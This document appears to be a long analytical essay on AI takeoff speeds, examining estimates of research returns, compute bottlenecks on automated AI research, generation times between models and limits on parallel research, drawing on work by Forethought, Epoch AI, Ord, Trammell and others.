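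Ho and Whitfill find central values of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, but with wide 90% intervals:

- **Language models:** 1.07 to 3.21, with a central value of 1.89.
- **Computer vision:** 0.73 to 2.09, with a central value of 1.26.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a system learns by trial and error: 0.38 to 2.71.

Only the interval for language models, the most relevant field, lies wholly above 1, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that the best way forward is to run experiments.

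The biggest problem is that compute grew rapidly over the same period. Ho and Whitfill calculate their figures as if the improvement in software came from researchers, but some of it may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that work well only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves performance at high training compute but helps much less at low compute. Forethought adds that each increase in compute may have given researchers new easy discoveries to make at that scale. In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed and these discoveries run out, so *r* could be lower than the historical figures.

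Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms improve capabilities only up to a limit set by training compute. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving too, however good the algorithms became. But they also describe a way progress might continue. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because those were the ones they needed as compute grew. With fixed compute, they or their AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they have.

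The estimates could also be too low, because most cover only the first and longest phase of training and leave out later training and better software for connecting models to tools. They may also undervalue capability, if one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot. Other errors could make the estimates either too high or too low. For example, Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful.

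Forethought tries to adjust for some of this. It starts from historical estimates of *r* and raises them by up to a factor of two for improvements outside basic training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because compute would be fixed. These adjustments are rough judgements and are large enough to move *r* from one side of 1 to the other. On this evidence, progress could plausibly either accelerate or slow down after full automation.

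### A fully automated laboratory that slows down

Forethought calculates how progress slows if software quality is doubling every month when the laboratory reaches full automation and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. The first takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Only two more doublings finish in the second year. If *r* is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

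Progress in the first year is fast even with an *r* of 0.7. Forethought compares it very roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined, and notes that it would start from systems that can already automate AI research. A feedback loop that fades out could still produce a fast takeoff if the important milestones lie within the thirtyfold gain. If they lie far beyond it, the takeoff is slow even though AI does all the research.

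### Self-sustaining acceleration

Acceleration doesn't have to wait for full automation. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up although human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition for it has no term for the share of research that AI does. It multiplies three elasticities, each of which measures how much one quantity rises, in percentage terms, when another rises by 1%:

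return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is *r* again, but research effort now includes compute as well as labour. Together, the other two elasticities measure how much research effort grows when algorithms improve. Chan and colleagues assume that E = kA, which sets the product of these two elasticities to 1. The product may be lower in a laboratory that still depends on people, and *r* then has to be higher to make up for it.

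Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on this condition. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The remaining elasticity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research more than about 15% more productive.

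Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per ECI point. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain for engineers overstates the gain for research as a whole. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

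The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would exceed it.

But the tenfold estimate fits badly with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and combined with that, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency should raise the ECI by about 25 points a year. The actual rise has been about 15 points, which is much closer to the 16 to 18 that a threefold gain would imply. The estimate that AI research has so far been below the threshold therefore seems reasonable, though 9% is an average over more than a year and the latest models may be worth more per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep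 rising.

### How a weaker loop still speeds up progress

AI still speeds up progress below the threshold. With a gain of 9% a point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6. Suppose human labour and other outside inputs keep growing as before. They improve the algorithms directly, and the better algorithms make AI more useful for finding further improvements. If the strength of the loop stays constant at *x*, where *x* is less than 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast as it would without the loop.

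| Strength of the loop | Growth compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Accelerates without outside growth |

This has the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law, but *x* is not the share of work that AI does. A laboratory that has automated most of its tasks could have a weaker loop than one that has automated fewer, if each of its new models adds less to what the previous one could do. Below the threshold, the faster growth also depends on outside inputs, so the progress of a laboratory with a loop of 0.6 would slow down if it stopped adding researchers and compute.

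Cunningham and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the strength of the loop from a company's accounts. Under their assumptions, the response of research effort to AI capabilities equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates of that number from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even full automation, with the entire budget spent on running AI researchers, would fall just short.

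That calculation includes gains from more capable AI but not from AI that is cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues add the gains from cheaper AI in a larger model, where they can push a laboratory over the threshold. The researchers think this part of the loop is currently weak. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while further spending on human researchers kept producing gains. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they are slight evidence about AI research in general, but they do show how a laboratory could run many more AI researchers without getting much more research.

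### Acceleration while people still do some of the work

Tadepalli examines whether progress can keep accelerating if people remain essential. He models a laboratory where the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires two conditions to hold.

One condition concerns capability, which in this model means the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If the share left to humans shrinks too slowly, those tasks limit overall progress. The other condition concerns efficiency, or how much research AI produces with a given amount of compute on the tasks it can already do. Without efficiency gains, automating more tasks only spreads the same compute over more work. Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth among AI researchers.

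How much the human tasks limit progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it can't at all, the elasticity is 0 and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. With 10% of the work left for humans, research can then be at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's main estimate of the elasticity is 0.61, which raises that limit to more than 300 times. But a laboratory could approach the limit only if it had almost unlimited AI labour, so efficiency still matters even when the limit is high.

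Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon" to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans. He then counts only the part of the time horizon's growth that comes from software, since compute is fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

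Each condition holds when a ratio like *r* is above 1. The ratio for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is lower because AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown almost as fast. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though he cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency growth affected the result more than all the other inputs combined.

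The capability estimate seems more open to methodological objections, since it assumes that only task length makes research hard to automate. A quick decision about which experiment to run may be harder for AI than a long programming job. If so, the human share could shrink more slowly than METR's data suggest, and the capability condition would be met less often.

Automation outside software could strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make one another more productive, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other fields leads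 to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

The hardware loops matter because the software loop may not sustain acceleration by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that it will at about 50%, compared with 65% for the loop that improves chip technology and 80% for the loop that produces more chips. But the hardware loops take longer to have an effect.

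In 37% of Tadepalli's simulations, the capability condition holds but the efficiency condition fails. The share of research tasks done by AI still rises towards 100%, but the growth rate falls. In the 49% where both conditions hold, progress accelerates even though people never disappear from the research. The automated share rises in both groups, so a rising share doesn't show whether progress will accelerate. The groups differ in whether each round of research makes AI labour plentiful enough to sustain the next. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they need to test their ideas.

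## Automated research held back by experimental compute

A laboratory could have millions of AI researchers and still make slow progress if they spend most of their time waiting for the compute they need to test their ideas. This is the main way that highly automated research could coincide with a slow takeoff. Whether it would happen depends on how easily extra research labour can substitute for experimental compute, and published estimates range from hardly at all to very easily.

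### Why ideas need experiments

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will help, and a trial on a small model can mislead them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model uses when relating the words of a text to one another. When the method appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so they saw little benefit. It became important only as models grew.

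Josephson's team also trained a reduced version of GPT-2, an early language model, with and without several well-known methods, and measured how much compute each one saved. Together, three methods that help at any scale cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. The team estimated that the transformer cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models, with little or no benefit in small ones. Josephson estimates that methods whose benefit depends on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

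That figure depends largely on one invention, the transformer, which together with its derivatives made up nearly all the scale-dependent methods the team found. The team also relied partly on the literature to sort the methods, without testing them at several scales. It left out the later phases of training, where labs often experiment on smaller models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly argues that if a method looks modest in small trials, a laboratory may need a lot of compute to recognise how good it is. A shortage of compute would then make good ideas harder to find as well as harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining has grown about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

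Large trials use a lot of compute. The final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million chip-hours, according to Josephson. A trial with 1% of that compute would occupy a thousand chips for about 13 days, and a hundred such trials would use as much compute as the final run. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person would design the trial sooner, but running it on those chips would still take 13 days. It could spread the trial over more chips, but then other trials would have to wait. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute already makes up between 59% and 75% of what a leading laboratory spends on research, with people accounting for the rest.

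### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is the pace of software progress.
- *L* is research labour, whether human or AI.
- *K* is experimental compute.
- *α* (alpha) is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

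The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). Here it is the elasticity between labour and compute, whereas the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses is the elasticity between different research tasks. Adding labour can raise the pace only up to a limit if *ρ* is below 0 (*σ* below 1), but without limit if *ρ* is 0 or more.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works through the formula with α = 0.5. It measures both inputs in today's amounts, so that *L*, *K* and *Y* all start at 1. With ρ = −0.2, ten times the labour has the following effect:

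1. L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or about 0.63.
2. K^ρ is still 1, and the average of the two is about 0.815.
3. 1/ρ is −5, and 0.815^−5 is about 2.8.

Research therefore goes about 2.8 times as fast. With a thousand times the labour, L^ρ falls to 0.25 and the average to 0.63, so research goes about 10 times as fast. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to 0 and the average to 0.5, so research goes 0.5^−5 = 32 times as fast.

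| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last row applies Amdahl's law to a laboratory that spends half its time on work that labour can't speed up. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of *ρ* in other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

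*α* can change the ceiling a good deal, though Forethought treats it as less important than *ρ*. If compute has two thirds of the weight, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending, the ceiling for *ρ* = −0.2 drops from 32 to about 7.6.

A ceiling on the pace of research doesn't determine how long a laboratory could sustain that pace. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and a laboratory suddenly gains unlimited AI labour, which speeds up research to a ceiling of 32 times its previous pace. The first doubling then takes about four days. Suppose also that each doubling makes the next one twice as hard, which is close to the estimates in the previous section. With compute fixed and no further gains from labour, the next four doublings take about 9, 17, 34 and 68 days. After about four and a half months, the software is 32 times as efficient. The next doubling again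 takes 4.5 months, as it did before automation, and later ones take longer.

With a ceiling of 4, the laboratory is back at its old pace after a little over three months, when the software has become only four times as efficient. A compute bottleneck could therefore allow a short burst of progress, with its size determined by the ceiling. After that, progress depends on how quickly the laboratory can get more chips.

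### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula inside an equation for the growth of software quality. They show that *σ* changes the condition for accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips:

- **σ above 1:** the returns to research effort, *r*, must exceed 1.
- **σ exactly 1:** *r* multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1.
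- **σ below 1:** new ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even a *σ* of exactly 1 makes acceleration much harder. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight and labour the rest, which lowers their central estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

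To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using ten times as much compute per employee, *σ* is 1. If it uses a hundred times as much, *σ* is 2, and if it uses only about three times as much, *σ* is 0.5.

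Whitfill and Wu analysed 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they treated compute itself as the input, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means that labour and compute substitute for each other easily. They then replaced compute with the number of "near-frontier" experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

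The estimates differ because they use two prices that moved in opposite directions. The price of a calculation fell sharply, and the companies bought far more calculations per employee, as one would expect if compute could replace people. But their training runs grew so much that the cost of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that people could not replace them. The dispute is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

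The estimate of −0.10 is weaker evidence than it appears. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, in every year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they can't observe any company trading researchers for experiments. The estimate mainly reflects how little headcounts responded to relative prices once the analysis accounts for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Even the 2024 figure is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

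The other estimate is also sensitive to assumptions. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, though within about one standard error of it. An estimate of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace if labour and compute had equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

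### The case for a bottleneck

With so little direct evidence, the argument for a bottleneck relies heavily on comparisons with other fields. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI research needs data from experiments as well as thought. Without more chips, a software-driven acceleration could last only until experiments limited it. AI could help make more chips, but only if companies used it widely in chip production and probably in the industries that supply chipmakers.

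Epoch AI points out that among the fields of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments contribute to progress, but it doesn't show whether extra researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. Progress might also have attracted the money that paid for the compute.

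Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. It also estimates *r* for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with detailed records of the tests its developers run on each proposed change. With the number of tests as the research input, the estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If *r* were exactly 0.83, progress in chess software would gradually slow even if every doubling of efficiency allowed twice as many tests. AI research may well be different, and the estimate doesn't rule out a value above 1.

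Epoch AI cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, and argues that this value would make a software-only acceleration end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought calculates that the same value would limit research to about six times today's pace, and isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold limit. Epoch AI may have used the calculation of a burst given above. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, a ceiling of six allows a sixfold gain in efficiency before research is back at its old pace.

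Epoch AI also observes that programmers had automated large parts of their own work, first with software libraries and then with language models, without a dramatic acceleration in science. But it wrote this when GPT-4.5 was current, before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. The observation also concerns the balance between different research tasks, and is weak evidence about the balance between labour and experiments. Epoch AI accepts that all this evidence is low-quality and can't rule out that AI research is an exception.

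### The growth of compute since 2012

Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold, while the research workforce has grown perhaps a few thousand-fold. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so if they were as hard to substitute for each other as they seem to be in factories, the extra compute should also have run into a ceiling because labour didn't keep up. The history of AI doesn't show such a ceiling.

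If labour and compute were in balance in 2012 and *ρ* is −0.2, labour would now be so scarce that 10% more compute would raise the pace of research by only about 1%. Laboratories would then have little reason to buy more chips for experiments, yet they spend most of their research budgets on compute. If the two are instead in balance today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that 10% more researchers would have raised the pace by only about 1%. That seems too little for a period when a few new ideas made such a difference. Values of *ρ* further below 0 make both problems worse.

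This is strong evidence against a low ceiling in the simplest version of the formula. It does not rule out a version in which more compute always helps, but labour can speed up the use of any given amount of compute only so much. The evidence is also weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown along with research compute, so the number of such experiments has not grown nearly a hundred-million-fold and may have fallen.

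### Learning from small experiments

Forethought replies that the falling number of near-frontier experiments counts against the theory. Over ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. If progress had depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. Human researchers may instead have learned what they needed from smaller trials, and automated researchers could perhaps learn from trials that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute.

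Josephson answers that the meaning of "small" has changed. A trial that a leading laboratory calls small may run on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Such mid-sized trials can reveal methods that depend on scale without a full-sized run. On this view, experiments need not stay near the frontier, but an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would still struggle because its small trials could no longer keep growing.

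Extrapolating from small experiments gets around the compute bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at it. If they can predict the results of a large experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same compute gives them a thousand times as many useful experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage of this kind, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The researchers would have to learn from a ten-thousandth of the compute, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on. Scale-dependent methods make this difficult, because a trial that is too small may show no benefit to extrapolate from.

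### Cheaper experiments

Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers.

This could remove the bottleneck. In the production function, doubling both labour and experiments doubles the pace for any value of *ρ*. If both rise in proportion to software quality, acceleration only requires *r* to exceed 1, however easily one can be substituted for the other.

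But the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments may not rise together. Much of the work on efficiency reduces the compute needed to run finished models, which gives a laboratory more AI researchers but doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to train the models they want to test. Suppose that a 1% increase in the number of AI researchers comes with an increase of only *d*% in the number of experiments. If *ρ* is negative and *d* is below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits the rate of progress, and progress accelerates only if *r* × *d* is greater than 1. With an *r* of 1.39, the average from the previous section, *d* would have to be above 0.72.

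Defenders of the bottleneck also answer that the level of capability doesn't stay fixed. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so a laboratory that uses its gains to train more capable models can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It could run more by holding the capability of its largest model steady for a while and reducing the compute that model needs. This would also give it more AI researchers, but its best model wouldn't become more capable until the laboratory started scaling up again.

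The production function alone isn't enough to settle this, because it describes how labour and compute combine at one moment and leaves out how accumulated ideas change both. Growth equations based on the work of the economist Charles Jones, like the one in the previous section, add that feedback, but they also allow impossibly fast progress. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, which uses the constant-elasticity formula to combine research effort with the existing quality of the software. Neither can fully make up for a lack of the other, so a million new researchers would have to improve the software in stages rather than in one huge jump. However, this version is even harder to estimate from data.

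### Choosing experiments more carefully

A laboratory with plenty of AI labour could also get more from each experiment by spending far longer choosing which ideas to try, designing better trials, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every piece of software involved. Forethought thinks these gains would be large enough to make a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. Estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck, because a washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

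Forethought adds that such estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could also be smarter and faster. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. If that is right, a ceiling of six would mean that AI could add almost nothing by surpassing the best human researchers. But the eight were guessing about a situation none of them has seen, and researchers may overrate the importance of talent.

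Sceptics answer that choosing experiments better brings a limited gain. If one experiment in fifty currently leads to an improvement, perfect selection could raise the yield at most fiftyfold. Ideas would continue to get harder to find, so once a laboratory was choosing its experiments as well as possible, each further improvement would take more compute than the last. On this view, careful selection makes the burst of progress larger but does not sustain it. A fiftyfold gain would still be very important for takeover, since it might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities.

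### Stretching the formula

All the ceilings in the table come from extrapolating the formula far beyond the data. Forethought points out that studies typically estimate *ρ* from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An automated laboratory might increase its labour by a factor of thousands or millions. Economists use the formula partly because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

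Estimates of *ρ* over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. Jones has suggested that a sudden increase in labour runs into bottlenecks at first, but that people later invent production methods that suit the new balance of inputs. In most industries this takes years or decades. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, and that they need only one good route to better AI. If large experiments need too much compute, the systems could work on extrapolating from small ones, or on the software that connects a model to its tools.

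This is a good reason to distrust the exact ceilings, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is high, because a formula that fails outside its range could err in either direction. Reorganising research that quickly may also be unrealistic, because finding out which new ways of working succeed could itself take experiments. Forethought also argues that, in theory, AI systems with unlimited labour could do an experiment's calculations in their heads and so replace compute completely. Forethought accepts that this isn't practical. AI systems themselves run on chips, so running the experiment directly would take far less compute.

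Forethought concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. But the exact value within that range matters fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is 32 times today's if *ρ* is 0 and only 10 times if it is −0.2. Although Forethought rejects the standard argument for a bottleneck, it gives only a 10% to 40% chance that, despite bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise at least a hundred-thousand-fold in under a year without more hardware.

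### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Laboratories could replace much of this argument with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and testing how well methods from small training runs work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

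The teams would need very different amounts of labour or compute. Ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 3.2 if *ρ* is 0 and by 2.8 if it is −0.2, a difference that luck could easily hide. A thousand times the labour would make the two values easy to tell apart. A laboratory couldn't give one team a thousand times as many people, but it could use AI researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute in such an experiment. It could also cut compute instead of adding labour. With 1% of its usual compute, a team would keep 10% of its pace if *ρ* is 0, about 6% if *ρ* is −0.2 and about 2% if *ρ* is −1.

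A laboratory would also need to vary the size of its trials to find out whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It could give two groups of teams the same labour and total compute, but let one group run trials up to 1% of the size of the laboratory's largest training run and limit the other to 0.01%. It would then test the best methods from both groups in a much larger run, so that methods that work only in small models didn't count as successes. If the group with small trials did almost as well, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle to automated research. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of automated researchers would show whether they were getting better at learning from small trials.

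The final test is expensive, and Ho and Whitfill note that few organisations have enough compute to run it at the frontier. The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show which input is scarcer today, but would reveal little about the effect of a thousandfold increase in AI labour. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41% when *ρ* is 0 and 33% when it is −1, and few managers could estimate precisely enough to distinguish the two.

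## Other reasons an automated laboratory may progress slowly

An automated laboratory may progress slowly even if it has plenty of compute for experiments. It has to train a model before that model can help with the next round of research, and some research steps can't start until others have finished. It may also run short of useful data, or a government may limit how fast it can go.

### The time between generations

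Suppose a laboratory spends three months designing a model and three months training it before starting the next. It produces two models a year. If AI researchers cut the design time to almost nothing, it produces about four. A million more AI researchers wouldn't add a fifth unless they found a way to shorten the training. The laboratory could design one model while another trains, but the model in training couldn't help with the design.

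The growth equation for automated research leaves out this wait. It treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. If the returns to research effort (*r*) stay above 1, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, divides the process into separate generations instead. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions both hold:

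- **The generation times add up to a finite total.** They have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a limited period.
- **The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.** The gains can stay the same size or even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

A slow cycle limits progress even if each generation brings a bigger gain than the last. If every generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below a week.

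Even a generation time that shrinks towards zero may not shrink fast enough. The table compares three laboratories whose first generation takes three months.

| Generation time | 10 generations | 100 generations | Infinitely many generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at three months | 30 months | 25 years | Never |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on | 8.8 months | 15.6 months | Never |
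| Falls by 20% each time | 13.4 months | Just under 15 months | 15 months |

Only the laboratory in the last row could reach infinite capability, but the one in the middle row completes its first ten generations sooner. The amount of progress within a year or two matters most for takeover, and the theorem puts no useful limit on it.

Growth can outpace any exponential even when the generation time is fixed. An exponential multiplies software efficiency by the same factor in each generation. Suppose each model is so much better at research that this factor grows. The first new model doubles efficiency, and the next three multiply it by 4, 16 and 256. With a three-month cycle, efficiency rises about 33,000-fold in a year. This couldn't last, because the sixth generation would pass even the highest physical limit that Davidson and Houlden consider.

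Ord finds a more modest pattern plausible, in which each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor. Growth accelerates while AI shortens the cycle between generations, holds at a high but steady rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and slows as capability nears some ceiling. A laboratory that gains 50% per generation improves 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle, about 5-fold with a three-month cycle and about 130-fold with a one-month cycle.

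A minimum generation time therefore rules out endless acceleration, but it may still allow a very fast takeoff. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. He also warns that larger jumps between models would prevent society from learning from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A laboratory that released four models a year, each far ahead of the last, might give people less warning than one that improved a little every week.

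The minimum length of the cycle depends on what the laboratory is improving. According to Ord, an AI system can redesign the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but a better method for the main phase of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements soon because they don't change the model itself.

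Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around long training runs. A laboratory could keep training the same model instead of starting again, or it could use more efficient methods to finish sooner. If its methods became four times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model in about three weeks instead of three months, but it would give up the better model that three months could have produced. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either approach can go. Better AI will probably shorten the cycle considerably but not eliminate it.

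### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

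Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Another example is software that lets teams of AI agents coordinate their work.

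The growth equation already allows for some duplication of effort, through *λ*. But if *λ* is 0.5, every doubling of the workforce makes progress about 41% faster, whether the laboratory has a thousand researchers or a billion. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a laboratory can use at any one time. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly that ceiling rises:

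- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual forecasts of an explosion are unaffected.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Past data can't show which case applies, because the estimates of *r* come from a period when, Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers could therefore reach a ceiling that no human laboratory has come near.

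There are two reasons for such a ceiling, and the first is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and spread themselves over promising ideas. They have big advantages over people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and doesn't need years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. A greater weakness at present is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter human brains, so they may eventually be able to build more varied teams.

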